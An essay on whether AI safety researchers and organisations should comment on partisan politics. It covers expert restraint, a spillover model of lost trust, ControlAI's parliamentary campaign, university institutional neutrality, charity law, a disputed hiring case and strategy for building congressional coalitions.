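Winga thinks professionals are lucky compared with politicians, who have to hold a position on everything. An expert can say a question is outside their expertise, and people will respect the answer. He cites a public conversation between Senator Bernie Sanders and Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate and AI pioneer. To illustrate the power of persuasion, Hinton remarked that someone could get a crowd to invade the Capitol just by talking to them. Sanders paused for a long time, then changed the subject, although he probably agreed. Winga believes Sanders saw that the remark was damaging Hinton's credibility. He may be right, but the pause is weak evidence of what Sanders was thinking.

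One of Winga's readers argued for restraint on the grounds that understanding even a small subfield takes a great deal of work, so the more subjects someone has opinions about, the less time they can have spent on each. Listeners are then right to trust each opinion less, even if they share all of the speaker's politics.

Winga is strict about public speech but fairly relaxed about everything else. He says experts can discuss anything with friends, attend a council meeting as private citizens, and voice uncontroversial opinions, such as that technology usually does good. If they care more about another cause, he thinks they should work on that instead of trying to do both. He also suggests that people with a history of provocative posts consider deleting some, because the AI industry will look for material to use against them.

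### When a post pays

The shared account is an example of a familiar problem in economics. When boats fish in common waters, each crew keeps its own catch but all the crews suffer as the stock runs down, so each fishes too much. Someone who posts about immigration similarly keeps the attention, the new followers and what Kuran identified as the satisfaction of speaking one's mind, while colleagues suffer part of the harm without having had any say.

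A simple condition shows when a post is worth it. Suppose that all that matters is how far people trust the field about AI. Let *a* be the share of the speaker's audience who agree with the post, and *g* the trust that each of them gains on average. Let *b* be the share who disagree, and *c* the trust that each of them loses. Let *s* be the total spillover, meaning the trust that colleagues lose with their own audiences. The post helps the field if

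*a* × *g* − *b* × *c* − *s* > 0.

The speaker doesn't feel *s*, and so gains from posting whenever *a* × *g* is greater than *b* × *c*.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a researcher posts about immigration, and 60% of the audience agree, 25% disagree and 15% don't care. Each person who agrees trusts the researcher one point more, and each person who disagrees trusts them two points less. The researcher gains an average of 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1 points per listener. But the post also lowers trust in each of twenty colleagues, whose audiences are the same size, by 0.01 points per listener. Together the colleagues lose 0.2 points, so the field has a net loss of 0.1 points.

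If all twenty-one people write a post like this, each gains 0.1 points from their own post and loses 0.2 points in total from the other twenty, so everyone ends up 0.1 points worse off.

The result depends on how much the post harms each colleague and, even more, on the audience. The field would gain if each colleague lost less than 0.005 points. It gains 0.6 points if 90% of the audience agrees and 5% disagrees, but loses 0.65 if 45% are on each side. The argument for restraint is therefore strongest for people who address mixed audiences, such as legislators from several parties, and much weaker for people who mostly talk to those who share their politics.

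Political posts also change who is listening. Suppose that everyone who disagreed with the first post stops listening. Of those who remain, 80% agree with the researcher and nobody disagrees, so the next post gains 0.8 points per listener and appears to lose none. It looks like a success even after subtracting the spillover. But the researcher has lost the quarter of the original audience who most needed persuading. Anyone who judges political posts by how current followers respond will conclude that the posts are getting safer.

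The spillover also helps explain why an employer might care about posts that an employee thinks are harmless. If Ngo's posts had put off recruits, as Irving reportedly feared, the loss would have fallen almost entirely on Resolution. Withdrawing the offer made Ngo bear consequences for the posts as well.

Ngo's claim about the value of a right-wing colleague implies that the spillover can also run in the other direction. One of Winga's readers similarly suggested that if safety experts take both sides in public, people in each political camp will find an expert they trust. Winga answered that most experts will be the first informed person a listener has heard on AI, so the listener won't be comparing several. He would prefer to recruit existing influencers of many political persuasions and keep the experts neutral.

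His answer is convincing for the general public but less so for officials, who meet many people from the field and could easily notice that one of them is a conservative. The sign of *s* may therefore depend on the audience. Experiments on political statements by scientists give some idea of the real values, but the condition leaves out any effect a post has apart from trust, including the corrections that Ngo received from strangers.

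### Bluntness about AI itself

People who follow Winga's advice can still warn about AI as strongly as they like. Many advocates of restraint think researchers' warnings are too mild. Mateusz Bagiński and Samuel Buteau argue that people who joined AI companies to make AI safer, but privately think the race between those companies is unacceptably dangerous, should publicly support a ban on AGI. This would also have been good advice for Ngo's cautious former colleagues at OpenAI. Criticising an AI company about AI is core political speech, and the case for restraint gives no reason to avoid it.

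ControlAI is blunt about AI but describes its work in the United States as "strictly non-partisan". Andrea (2026) writes in *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report* that its staff inform lawmakers about the risks of superintelligence "without mincing words". Its longest campaign is in Britain, where it began approaching politicians in December 2024 with about three policy advisers and no contacts in parliament. The advisers ask each politician to sign ControlAI's *Campaign Statement*, which refers to warnings from scientists and AI executives about human extinction, says that superintelligent AI would compromise national and global security, and calls for binding regulation of the most powerful systems.

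In *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez recalls being told at the outset that lawmakers would never support such strong wording. By mid-May 2025 she had briefed more than 70 of them, and one in three of the lawmakers ControlAI met had signed. lgonza's *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?* reports 125 signatories by 5 May 2026, with 93 at Westminster, split almost equally between the Commons and the Lords, and 32 in the devolved legislatures of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. ControlAI's website, *Superintelligent AI*, now gives the number as "over 125".

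lgonza and a co-writer compared the campaign with eight others in Britain and judged it among the fastest. They belong to a volunteer community that ControlAI staff helped to found, and they disclose this. Their own figures include one campaign that moved faster in the Commons. The People's Pledge, which called for a referendum on membership of the European Union, signed up 87 MPs in about 12 months from 2011, while ControlAI signed up roughly 46 in 16 months. But the People's Pledge had a wealthy donor as its chairman, early support from Boris Johnson and a subject that politicians had argued about for decades. Few of the politicians ControlAI approached knew much about AI.

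In September 2026 the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill, drafted by ControlAI, to prohibit artificial superintelligence. Bills of this kind very rarely become law, as the law firm Pinsent Masons noted in *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*. More than 70 MPs and peers then asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support Sobel's bill. Stan (2026) reported in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* that they included Labour, Conservative, Liberal Democrat and Scottish National Party politicians and 15 former ministers. The government refused. Ben Lake of the Welsh nationalist party Plaid Cymru, who had signed ControlAI's statement, secured the first debate in the Commons chamber on regulating advanced AI. Davies (2026) previewed the debate on 19 November in *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI*.

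Eleven days later Burnham told a parliamentary committee that humans must always keep control of AI. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the Prime Minister's Office announced that he would seek an international agreement on this through Britain's G20 presidency. The announcement mentioned briefings from the government's AI Security Institute and a recent cyberattack on a government department, but not ControlAI. The proposed agreement falls well short of a ban.

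The campaign is good evidence that politicians from several parties will sign a blunt statement about AI. It is weaker evidence for staying silent on other political issues, because there was no comparison campaign whose advisers also posted about, say, immigration. Winning support from every party may also be easier in Britain than in the United States. And a public campaign is hard to reconcile with the EA Forum contributor's hope of keeping AI in the hands of a small circle of experts, since social movements are one of the things that draw public attention to an issue.

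García Martínez's account of the briefings, however, shows how much an advocate can depend on other experts' credibility. When she simply said that AI might cause human extinction, politicians would ask how, and she lacked the standing to convince them by herself. So she began with the 2023 statement in which scientists and executives called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. She let the politicians read the list of signatories and explained who the leading AI scientists Hinton and Yoshua Bengio were. If a Conservative peer had come to regard Hinton as a left-wing commentator, she would have lost some of her best evidence through no fault of her own.

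### Can experts be neutral, and does it help?

A reader of Winga's advice objected that audiences are very good at guessing an expert's politics and that media training can't prevent it. The reader's example was a doctor during the Covid pandemic who says only that large outdoor gatherings carry some risk. Listeners will assume that the doctor wants to help officials justify whatever policy those officials already prefer. The reader thought the doctor should instead state the medical evidence and then say openly that, for example, a particular protest is important enough to justify the risk. This will annoy people who dislike the protest, but they will be able to tell the medical evidence from the doctor's political opinion.

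This objection concerns *c* in the condition. If opponents have already guessed the researcher's politics, they have already lost most of the trust they would lose, so a post does little further harm. If *c* falls from 2 points to 0.4 in the invented example, the post benefits the field by 0.6 − 0.1 − 0.2 = 0.3 points.

Winga's argument about ammunition is a partial answer, because a lobbyist who wants to discredit an expert can do much more with a quotation than with a guess about the expert's politics. But if an institute's staff come from the same universities, live in the same cities and share funders, outsiders will infer a party alignment even if nobody there ever posts about politics.

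Other readers pointed out that experts who stick to their subject have not done well lately. One argued that public trust in professionals is very low, that influencers now shape elections and policy, and that scientists had tried being professional about climate change and vaccines and failed. Another replied that experts lost trust because they didn't keep to their subject, citing doctors who approved of breaking Covid restrictions for social justice. A few prominent cases like that could damage a whole profession, as the shared account would predict. But these cases can't explain why people distrust experts whose purely technical advice turned out to be wrong or unwelcome.

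ControlAI deals with low trust in experts partly by paying popular creators to promote its message. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that one paid collaboration on YouTube drew 1.6 million views, while all the videos on ControlAI's own channel in 2025 and 2026 drew just over 8,000. This fits Winga's plan, in which influencers reach the public and professionals stay neutral. Professional neutrality probably matters most in private meetings with politicians, who value an adviser with no obvious party interest, and least on social media, where many people will never see a neutral expert.

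### Where AI policy ends

The case for restraint assumes that people can tell politics about AI from other politics, but many subjects contain both.

| Subject | Policy on AI | Unrelated commentary |
|---|---|---|
| War | Whether an army may use AI weapons that choose their own targets | Whether a particular war is just |
| Surveillance | Whether the state may use AI to monitor a whole population | How much money the police should have |
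| Immigration | Whether foreign AI researchers can get visas | How many immigrants a country should admit |
| Concentration of power | Who controls the most powerful models | Whether a president has exceeded the powers of the office |

The division is less clean than it looks in the table. If an immigration agency uses an AI model to choose whom to deport, an expert who criticises the model's error rate is talking about AI, but most listeners will hear an opinion about deportation. And if a president who has exceeded the powers of the office also controls the most powerful models, both entries in the last row describe the same danger.

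When AI risk overlaps with another subject, Winga advises experts to show that they understand the main positions and then explain where AI risk does or doesn't bear on them. For example, when Europeans ask whether banning superintelligence would damage the economy or relations with the United States, he would summarise the different views and then say that uncontrolled superintelligence would be worse under any of them. This works because people on every side of an economic argument want to survive, but it works less well when the disagreement is about the AI policy itself.

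In February 2026 the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, attacked effective altruism by name during a dispute with Anthropic, which had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. A reader told Winga that his advice had aged badly, since it would now be hard to keep the movement out of partisan politics. Winga replied that the hostility towards Anthropic resulted from experts straying into partisan politics. He may be right that an existing reputation made the attack easier, but the dispute was about what the military could do with AI. An expert who had never commented on anything else would still have had to take a side or stay silent about a central question of AI policy.

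*Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (Office of Rep. Min, 2026) describes a House roundtable where John McGuire, a Virginia Republican, worried that a model might refuse on moral grounds to let American forces take lethal action. Many safety researchers would want a model to refuse some orders, and they can't explain why without saying something about who should control the use of force.

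The Democratic congressman Ted Lieu describes another case, in which a Commerce Department export control directive of 12 June 2026 led to Anthropic's two most powerful models going offline. The government thought the models' safeguards were too weak to prevent catastrophic cyberattacks. Lieu objects that the government had to improvise with a trade rule not designed for AI emergencies. An AI safety organisation could hardly ignore the directive, since the government had done roughly what the field often asks for. But the same administration had recently been fighting Anthropic, so praising the directive could sound like support for Trump, and criticising it could sound like support for the Democrats.

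In cases like these, distinguishing between claims is more useful than distinguishing between subjects. An expert can make claims about AI policy, such as whether the safeguards were weak and whether the government had a sound procedure for deciding. But claiming that the administration was punishing an enemy requires evidence that AI researchers don't usually have. This distinction won't stop people from hearing a partisan message, but it gives the expert a reason for speaking that people in either party could accept.

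### When the abuse of power involves AI

The most serious objection is that silence can defeat the purpose it is meant to protect. The July essay gives the field two central aims, to keep humanity from dying and to keep it from being fully disempowered. One reader thought AI would most probably kill everyone by way of a dictatorship, with powerful people using it to dominate everyone else before something worse took over. If that is right, a government that uses AI to escape the control of courts and voters is part of the danger that AI safety exists to prevent, and opposing it is load-bearing politics by the essay's definition. An institute that stays silent to keep its influence in government will have failed to use that influence when it mattered.

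Someone who favours restraint can answer that this reasoning has no limit. Independent courts, honest elections and a free press all make it harder to seize power with AI, so an AI safety organisation could justify commenting on every court case and every corrupt official, and the rule would no longer restrict anything. Civil liberties groups already watch for ordinary abuses and know more about them. Another statement from an AI institute would add little, and the institute might lose its access to the party in power.

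That answer is right about ordinary abuses, but it fails when people in AI safety know something that civil liberties groups don't, such as how much a new model would help a security agency identify dissidents. A sensible version of restraint would let experts speak when a claim depends on their knowledge of AI and they would say the same about either party. It would have spared Ngo the one-sidedness he now regrets, because he wouldn't have commented on either party's corruption. It would also require an institute to object when a government it works closely with uses AI to track critics, even if the institute would lose that government's goodwill.

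## The case for neutral organisations and free individuals

Winga's rules limit what experts say publicly. Another way to protect credibility is for the organisation to take no position on disputed questions outside its purpose, while its staff say what they like under their own names. Universities call this institutional neutrality, and they have argued about it for almost sixty years.

### The Kalven Report

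In February 1967, during student protests against the Vietnam War, the president of the University of Chicago asked a committee of seven professors, chaired by the law professor Harry Kalven, to write a statement on the university's role in politics. The *Kalven Report* (Kalven, Franklin, Kolb and colleagues, 1967) starts from the university's purpose, which is to discover, improve and spread knowledge. This work leads individual professors and students to criticise society. The university houses and supports these critics, but "it is not itself the critic".

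The committee's main argument is about protecting members who hold minority views, and has little to do with reputation. A university cannot require its members to agree about social policy, so whenever it takes a side, it censures those who disagree. Voting doesn't solve this, because a professor who loses the vote then disagrees with her employer as well as her colleagues. All members are free to speak if the university takes no position. The committee therefore paired neutrality with "the fullest freedom" for individuals to take part in politics, and with a duty to provide a forum for argument.

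The committee allowed for crises in which society threatens the university's mission or free inquiry, and the university is obliged to fight back, as Chicago had done when legislators investigated it for communism. The committee also recognised that a university sometimes has to act as an institution, for example when it owns property, accepts money or awards honours. It thought such dealings might, in exceptional cases, conflict so badly with important social values that the university should weigh the consequences.

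George Stigler, an economist on the committee, disliked that last concession. According to The Chicago Maroon, the university's student newspaper, his colleague Gilbert White expected few such cases and would have left them to administrators, while Stigler wanted the university to express no social or political values at all. In a comment added to the published text, Stigler wrote that the university should act honourably as an employer and property owner but should not use those activities to foster any moral or political values. His comment is the part of the document closest to the Resolution case because it mentions employment, which his colleagues' examples did not include.

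The reasoning needs adapting for AI safety. A university can do its work without a view on most public questions, but an AI safety organisation exists because its founders hold a view about AI, so core political speech is part of its mission. The argument about minorities still applies to some AI policy. If half the researchers at an institute favour a ban on superintelligence and half think a ban would backfire, an official statement for either side puts the other half at odds with their employer. The committee distinguished universities from lobbies. ControlAI is a lobby whose staff know its position when they join, so it can campaign for a ban without silencing anybody. A research institute like Resolution has more reason to let its staff argue about a ban in their own names.

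### What happened when universities adopted the rule

Few universities followed Chicago at first. Reason reported that only eight colleges had an official neutrality policy before Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October 2023. University presidents then faced demands to condemn one side or the other, and many decided not to issue statements at all. Heterodox Academy's *The Rising Tide of Institutional Statement Neutrality* counts at least 148 institutions in the United States and Canada with such a policy by the end of 2024. The group campaigns for these policies and had called for them in February 2024. In Britain, AFFS (2026), another campaign group, found that 32 of 175 universities had made a formal public commitment. Among the 24 research universities of the Russell Group, the number rose from three to seven in two years.

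Estimates of how common neutrality now is differ widely. The College Fix compared a list of 157 adopters with the 2,600 or more four-year colleges in the United States, a share of about 6%. But in a survey discussed by Heterodox Academy, 29% of college presidents said their institution had a policy on neutrality. The difference may come partly from who answered the survey and partly from what they meant by neutrality. The American Association of University Professors complains that the term has no single definition. Some people use it for silence by university leaders, and others for a ban on statements by academic departments.

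The second meaning worries supporters of the original idea. An essay in The Chronicle of Higher Education argues that professors asked administrators to keep quiet in 1967, but administrators now order professors to do so. Its example is Chicago itself, which in 2023 stopped departments from publishing acknowledgements that their buildings stand on Native American land.

Moody (2026) reports in *Colleges Using Institutional Neutrality to Suppress Speech* that some colleges have gone further and applied neutrality to students. At Cape Fear Community College in North Carolina, a student actor heard two hours before the opening night of a modernised Greek tragedy that administrators wanted protest slogans taken off the set. At the University of Utah, an official told a student to change an Earth Day flier that mentioned the unequal effects of climate change. Officials cited neutrality or state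 laws in these cases. A free speech advocate told Moody that the officials had the rule backwards, because it is meant to leave debate to students and teachers.

These are only a few cases among many campuses, but they show how the compromise can fail. An organisation's silence is easy to see and enforce, but nobody is required to protect individuals' freedom to speak, and an administrator who fears a complaint has a strong incentive to neglect it.

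### What charity law requires

Many AI safety organisations are charities, so the law already bars them from some political commentary. American charities usually register under section 501(c)(3) of the tax code, which lets donors deduct their gifts. According to the IRS summary *Restriction of political campaign intervention by Section 501(c)(3) tax-exempt organizations*, these charities may not directly or indirectly support or oppose any candidate for public office. A charity that does so can lose its tax exemption and have to pay excise taxes. Charities may still hold public forums, publish voter guides and register voters if they don't favour any candidate.

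The law bars 501(c)(3) charities from endorsing parties, but the IRS (2007) told them that they can argue for or against issues and, to a limited extent, for or against legislation. People in the field sometimes think the ban is wider than this. One contributor to the EA Forum, listing reasons why effective altruists avoid politics, wrote that 501(c)(3) groups cannot engage in political advocacy. An AI charity can publish a brief in favour of licensing, and the ban on electioneering would leave it free to decide whether to publish one about an unrelated issue, such as a foreign war.

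An organisation that wants to do more can take another legal form. A 501(c)(4), or social welfare organisation, can lobby without a fixed limit and can back candidates as long as this is not its main activity, but its donors cannot deduct their gifts. The law firm Cullinane Law explains that many charities that want to do a lot of lobbying set up a separate 501(c)(4). A 501(c)(4) may owe tax on some political spending, and the Congressional Research Service's *Tax-Exempt Organizations Under Internal Revenue Code Section 501(c)* notes that it must report its political activities publicly. A political action committee (PAC) exists to raise money and spend it on elections.

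The Charity Commission, which regulates charities in England and Wales, is stricter about subject matter, and its rules come close to making institutional neutrality a legal duty. A charity there may campaign for a change in the law only if this serves its charitable purpose, and political activity cannot be all it does. A British AI charity that issued a statement on immigration would have to explain what the statement had to do with AI.

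| | Argue for a policy | Lobby for a law | Back a candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| US 501(c)(3) charity | Yes | To a limited extent | Never |
| US 501(c)(4) organisation | Yes | Yes, without a fixed limit | Yes, if this is not its main activity |
| US political action committee | Yes | Not its usual work | Yes, this is its purpose |
| Charity in England and Wales | If it serves the charity's purpose | If it serves the charity's purpose and is not all the charity does | Never |

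American law also separates the person from the employer, much as Kalven's committee wanted. Nonprofit Issues (2006) quotes the IRS as saying that the ban on political campaigning by charities is not meant to restrict leaders "speaking for themselves, as individuals". In one of the agency's invented examples, reproduced in the Lawrence Journal-World's *Examples of what nonprofit organizations can and cannot do*, a hospital chief executive endorses a candidate in a newspaper advertisement that names the hospital but says titles are for identification only. The hospital has not broken the rule, because the candidate's campaign paid for the advertisement and the executive spoke personally. But a university president who gives a view of the election in the alumni newsletter may have broken it, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig. The law considers who paid, who published and in what capacity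 the person spoke, but a stranger who sees the hospital's name in the advertisement may not consider any of these.

Religious groups have been trying to loosen the ban, known as the Johnson Amendment. A federal judge in Texas dismissed their lawsuit in March 2026 (The Texas Tribune, 2026). Days later the government promised new guidance, but it will concern religious organisations (U.S. Treasury, *Treasury and IRS to Provide Guidance to Religious Organizations*, 2026). The Justice Department has asked an appeal court to revive the case, according to da Silva (*DOJ Asks Fifth Circuit to Revive NRB’s Johnson Amendment Case*, 2026), who writes for one of the groups that sued. Even if the groups win, the agreement they want covers only certain communications by churches. An AI institute should assume that the ban still applies to it in full.

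### Hiring

The Resolution case is a hard test for the compromise because an organisation that declines to comment on immigration must still decide whom it employs. Resolution never asked Ngo to speak for it and published nothing about his politics, yet he lost the job because of his opinions.

The argument for the founders is that hiring Ngo might have kept other recruits away. One reader described how this could happen without anyone behaving badly. Ngo might have been a fine researcher and a considerate colleague, but other good researchers might still have taken his posts as a sign of hostility, had sound reasons to be wary, and gone elsewhere. An employer who knew Ngo well could think them mistaken and still conclude that hiring him would do net harm. The same reader would not have guessed that all of this was true, and wanted to hear from several potential recruits before feeling confident.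 Another reader asked what the founders should do if they knew exactly how many qualified people would refuse to join, since at some number turning Ngo down would no longer be cowardice.

Resolution had almost 30 staff in August and hoped for between 40 and 80, so it had roughly 10 to 50 posts left to fill. If each recruit would be as hard to replace as Ngo, hiring him is a loss when more than one of them refuses to join because of him. One recruit is 10% of the total if there are 10 posts and 2% if there are 50. A founder could reasonably fear crossing such a low threshold. But Ngo had no impression that any particular candidate had objected, and people who dislike political vetting can refuse jobs as well. Ngo himself now advises against working there. The founders needed to compare how many recruits they would lose by hiring him with how many they would lose by vetting him, and nothing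 in his account suggests that they had an estimate of either.

Several readers thought no organisation could apply such a standard consistently. One considered Ngo's opinions milder than those of about 35% of Americans. This reader thought an employer who ruled out that 35%, and an equal share on the left, would be refusing to work with 70% of the country for reasons that had little to do with competence or integrity. Another said that a research group unable to talk to people like Ngo was giving up on half of America.

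The figures overstate how many potential recruits Resolution loses. It recruits from people who work on AI, who lean left, and one reader doubted that it was losing more than 10% of them. It also turned down one person who publishes his opinions, not everyone who shares them. But a rule that excludes only people who speak publicly gives everyone else a reason to keep quiet, and the organisation was supposed to stay silent so that individuals could speak freely.

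Several people who replied suspected that the founders' worry about recruits was a pretext. Whatever Irving's motives were, this kind of reason is hard to answer. A candidate can argue with an employer who says "I think your views are wrong", but has nobody to argue with if the employer says "others might mind", because the others are hypothetical. One reader thought an open objection would have been more honourable. Alignment research is partly philosophical and sometimes moral, so an employer could say frankly that a candidate's politics made it trust the candidate's judgement less. Another reader suspected that most people who say this have not thought about it and are rationalising a tribal reaction, but the candidate would still know what the objection was.

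English courts have dealt with the same problem. Kristie Higgs lost her job at a school after she shared Facebook posts that criticised teaching about gender and same-sex relationships. In 2025 the Court of Appeal ruled in her favour. An employer may not dismiss someone merely because it, or a third party whose good opinion it wants, objects to a belief that equality law protects. It may act if someone expressed a belief in an objectionable way, but its response must be proportionate. Equality law doesn't protect every political opinion, and Ngo's dispute never went to court. But the judges recognised that if other people's objections were enough to justify dismissal, the least tolerant outsider could decide whom an employer keeps.

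"Talking to Richard and hiring Richard are two different things," one reader wrote, and Kalven's committee would partly have agreed. A forum can welcome a speaker whom no department would employ. Resolution could invite Ngo to a seminar, read his papers and argue with him online, and get much of the benefit of his ideas without asking anyone to work with him. The reader who had worried about losing half of America accepted that there were real trade-offs, but thought that people now expect far too much protection from colleagues whose politics they find crazy. This reader added that an institute unable to build a culture that copes with such colleagues is probably worse at original thinking.

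Ngo would reply that his politics and his research can't be neatly separated. He thinks the same principles govern agents at every scale, so evidence about how societies and economies behave can improve technical work on alignment, and alignment research can improve our understanding of societies and economies. If he is right, an institute that hired him for agent foundations and wished he would drop the politics would be asking him to abandon part of the same line of thought. This is a problem for any rule that sorts speech by subject, but less so for the posts that caused the trouble, since a theory of agency doesn't depend on sharing an account that celebrates deportations.

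Variety of opinion was an argument on both sides. One reader guessed that Irving turned Ngo down because he wanted a more varied institute. Academics new to alignment would bring ideas from outside the rationalist community, which Ngo has been part of for years. An employer can want some kinds of variety without wanting every kind, and no staff of thirty could include them all. But if the newcomers come mostly from universities, they may vary in training and hardly at all in politics. That might matter for a question about how a Republican administration would react to a discovery, though it wouldn't for one about matrix algebra.

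### Measures short of refusal

Ngo offered to leave Resolution out of his Twitter profile. This is easy to do, and it helps with readers who would otherwise take a post for Resolution's opinion. It does little about Irving's reported fear, because a recruit who stays away over Ngo's posts already knows that they are his own and objects to having him as a colleague.

A written speech policy would help more, mainly because applicants could read it before accepting a job. Ngo learned that his curriculum was a problem only after he had accepted, and his account mentions no rule he could have checked beforehand. A policy could allow staff to say what they like about unrelated subjects in their own names, but not under the institute's name or through its channels. It could also list conduct that would count against them, such as abuse of colleagues. An applicant who found this too strict, or too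 lax, could apply elsewhere. The Charity Commission gives British charities similar advice in its 2023 guidance on social media. It respects the right of staff to speak on personal accounts and doesn't expect trustees to monitor them, but it warns that the public may connect a personal post with the charity.

AI companies have written rules about speech, though mostly for other purposes. In 2019 Google told its staff not to disrupt the working day with heated political arguments. OpenAI had departing employees sign agreements not to criticise the company, and dropped the practice in 2024 after journalists exposed it. Those agreements suppressed core political speech but left people free to post about immigration, the reverse of what either Winga or Kalven's committee would recommend. Employers in California, where many AI organisations have offices, have limited room to write stricter rules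 because state law forbids them to control their employees' political activities.

Ngo reports that Irving said he would have treated left and right alike, but an employer who bases decisions on how recruits will react can't easily do that. Suppose that 80% of recruits lean left and 20% lean right, and that one in ten people would refuse to work with someone who posts provocatively for the other side. A provocative right-winger then puts off 8% of recruits, while an equally provocative left-winger puts off 2%. With 50 positions to fill, that means losing four recruits rather than one. An employer who honestly applies the same standard to both sides would therefore still reject mostly right-wingers.

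Irving's assurance could be true if left-leaning academics dislike strident left-wing posts almost as much as right-wing ones, or if he was judging the posts' tone as well as their effect on recruits. A policy about conduct avoids the problem because it depends on what the person did, regardless of how many people on the other side might be offended. Before deciding, founders could check themselves by writing down a left-wing post that they would treat the same way. They would probably argue about which post was equivalent, and it would be useful to have that argument before a candidate's job depended on it.

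### When outsiders see the employer

In January 2026 several prominent AI researchers spoke out as individuals, as the compromise allows. After federal immigration agents killed Alex Pretti, a nurse, in Minneapolis, Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, condemned the killing on his personal account. So did Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, who said he normally avoids politics because he thinks he is most useful as a non-partisan expert. Olah was roughly following Winga's advice, but made an exception for events he found too shocking to ignore.

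The separation did not last long. Hundreds of technology workers signed an open letter asking their chief executives to call the White House, cancel contracts with the immigration agency and speak out. They were using their freedom as individuals to demand that their employers give up neutrality. By the end of the month, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had publicly criticised events in Minnesota, and Altman had told OpenAI's staff, in an internal message that reporters soon obtained, that the agency was going too far.

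Chief executives have the most difficulty speaking only for themselves. FIRE's *Institutional Neutrality and the Kalven Report*, a guide from an American free speech organisation, treats leaders who want to do so as a grey area, and few readers will believe that the head of a company is speaking only personally. The same is true, to a lesser degree, of anyone well known. News reports identified Dean and Olah by their employers because those affiliations made their opinions newsworthy.

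Kalven's committee could assume that nobody would mistake one professor's views for those of the University of Chicago, which had hundreds of professors and a reputation older than any of them. An AI safety institute with thirty staff can't assume this, because its reputation depends largely on its researchers' names. Resolution's founders, for example, counted on theirs to attract theorists. An institute that gains standing from what its staff are known for will also lose some when they become known for something else. A neutrality policy can't prevent this, since it controls only what the institute itself publishes.

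## The case for working through the parties

Both Winga and Kalven's committee wanted organisations to protect their standing by staying out of party politics. Others in the field think this gives up too much, because party politicians write the laws and choose the regulators. Anyone who wants governments to license AI developers has to win some of them over. People who accept this disagree about where to start. Some would join the left, some would court the populist right, some want committed supporters inside both parties, and some would keep AI out of the headlines and bargain in private. What each approach can achieve depends heavily on how many votes a law needs.

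### Sixty votes

Most bills can't reach a final vote in the US Senate until 60 of its 100 members agree to end debate. Republicans held 53 seats after the 2024 elections, so they needed seven Democratic votes, plus one more for each Republican who broke with the party. Democrats won control of Congress in November 2026, as Chow (2026) reported in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*. From January they will need Republican votes. With 51 seats, for example, they would need nine. They will also need Donald Trump's signature, or a two-thirds vote in each house to override a veto.

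Most bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster in the Senate, so it helps more to have many lukewarm supporters in both parties than a few dozen passionate ones in a single party. If the Senate is split 53 to 47, an AI bill that all 53 members of the majority love will still fail if everyone else opposes it, but one that 35 members of the majority and 25 of the minority can tolerate will pass.

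The ways around the 60-vote requirement suit AI policy badly. Reconciliation lets a simple majority pass bills on taxes and spending, but it excludes measures that affect the budget only incidentally, which would probably rule out a licensing system. A president can also act by executive order, without Congress, but the next president can undo the order just as easily, as Donald Trump did with Joe Biden's 2023 order on AI on his first day back in office.

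### Joining one side

Many major reforms have been partisan. No Republican voted for the final version of the Affordable Care Act of 2010, which extended health insurance to millions of Americans, or for the Inflation Reduction Act of 2022, the country's largest climate law. When others worried that AI safety might become a party issue, one EA Forum contributor argued that this would not be so bad. A party that adopts a cause brings voters, donors and sympathetic officials, and even in opposition it can make some progress through agencies and private philanthropy. The parties can also more easily ignore a proposal that both find agreeable.

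The same two laws show the risk. The Democrats passed the Affordable Care Act after a brief period in which they controlled exactly 60 Senate seats, and a Republican attempt to repeal much of it in 2017 failed by one vote. They passed the Inflation Reduction Act through reconciliation, which was possible because so much of it consisted of tax credits, and Republicans cut many of those credits in 2025. Millions of people would have noticed losing their health insurance, which gave some Republicans a reason to keep the Affordable Care Act. Few voters would notice if Congress repealed a rule about testing AI models, so a partisan AI law might fare more like the tax credits.

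People who want AI safety organisations to join one side usually mean the left. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* argues that Senator Bernie Sanders was a natural early ally because he has built his politics on resisting unaccountable billionaires, and preventing superintelligence requires much the same thing. In February 2026 Sanders met Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of Yudkowsky's research institute, at its offices in Berkeley. Alex McCoy, who runs left-wing coalition work at the campaign group Humans First, told Transformer that AI safety will never match the industry's money and influence unless it joins with groups that have members. He thinks the danger that worries AI safety researchers is a small set of investors and executives gathering enormous power with nobody to restrain them, and that lost jobs, surveillance and data centres are symptoms of it.

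Anton Leicht, who writes about AI politics, objects that such a coalition would turn AI safety into an "omnicause". Extinction is the main concern of only one member, so it is the easiest issue for the others to drop when they negotiate a law. A ban on new data centres can win public support without making any model safer. Transformer replies that existential risk may not reach Congress at all without allies, because a 2025 survey by the research group Seismic found that the public ranks it last among its worries about AI.

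Both points could be right, since a coalition that gets a subject onto the agenda may still lose control of the bill's contents. It is also unclear how warmly the left would welcome AI safety. A former Biden official told Politico that people in Silicon Valley see effective altruists as just to the right of Elizabeth Warren, while the left in Washington thinks they are "the devil".

### How much must allies agree on?

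In September 2025, several speakers at the National Conservatism Conference (NatCon) in Washington attacked the AI industry. They included Geoffrey Miller, an evolutionary psychologist with long-standing ties to effective altruism. LessWrong readers then argued over whether people working on AI safety should treat such critics as allies.

One reader counted eleven complaints about technology in an article about the conference, including mass unemployment, addiction, the suppression of conservative opinions, sexualised chatbots, offence to Christianity and rule by Silicon Valley executives with no national loyalty. The reader thought there was much to work with, especially the resistance to unaccountable power and to sacrificing everything in a race with China. The reader also noted that conservatives had far more power at the time than researchers who study bias in AI.

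Another reader found almost nothing in the list about AI safety. Many speakers would oppose things safety researchers want, such as sharing the income from automation, which Miller had called "UBI-based communism" (UBI is universal basic income). The few useful complaints already had support on the left. National conservatives would therefore be useful only as tie-breakers in single campaigns, such as the summer 2025 campaign against a proposed moratorium on state AI laws.

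This gives too little weight to deciding votes. If every Democrat in the Senate already supports a bill, the votes it still needs must come from Republicans, and it doesn't matter how many Democrats share a Republican's reasons.

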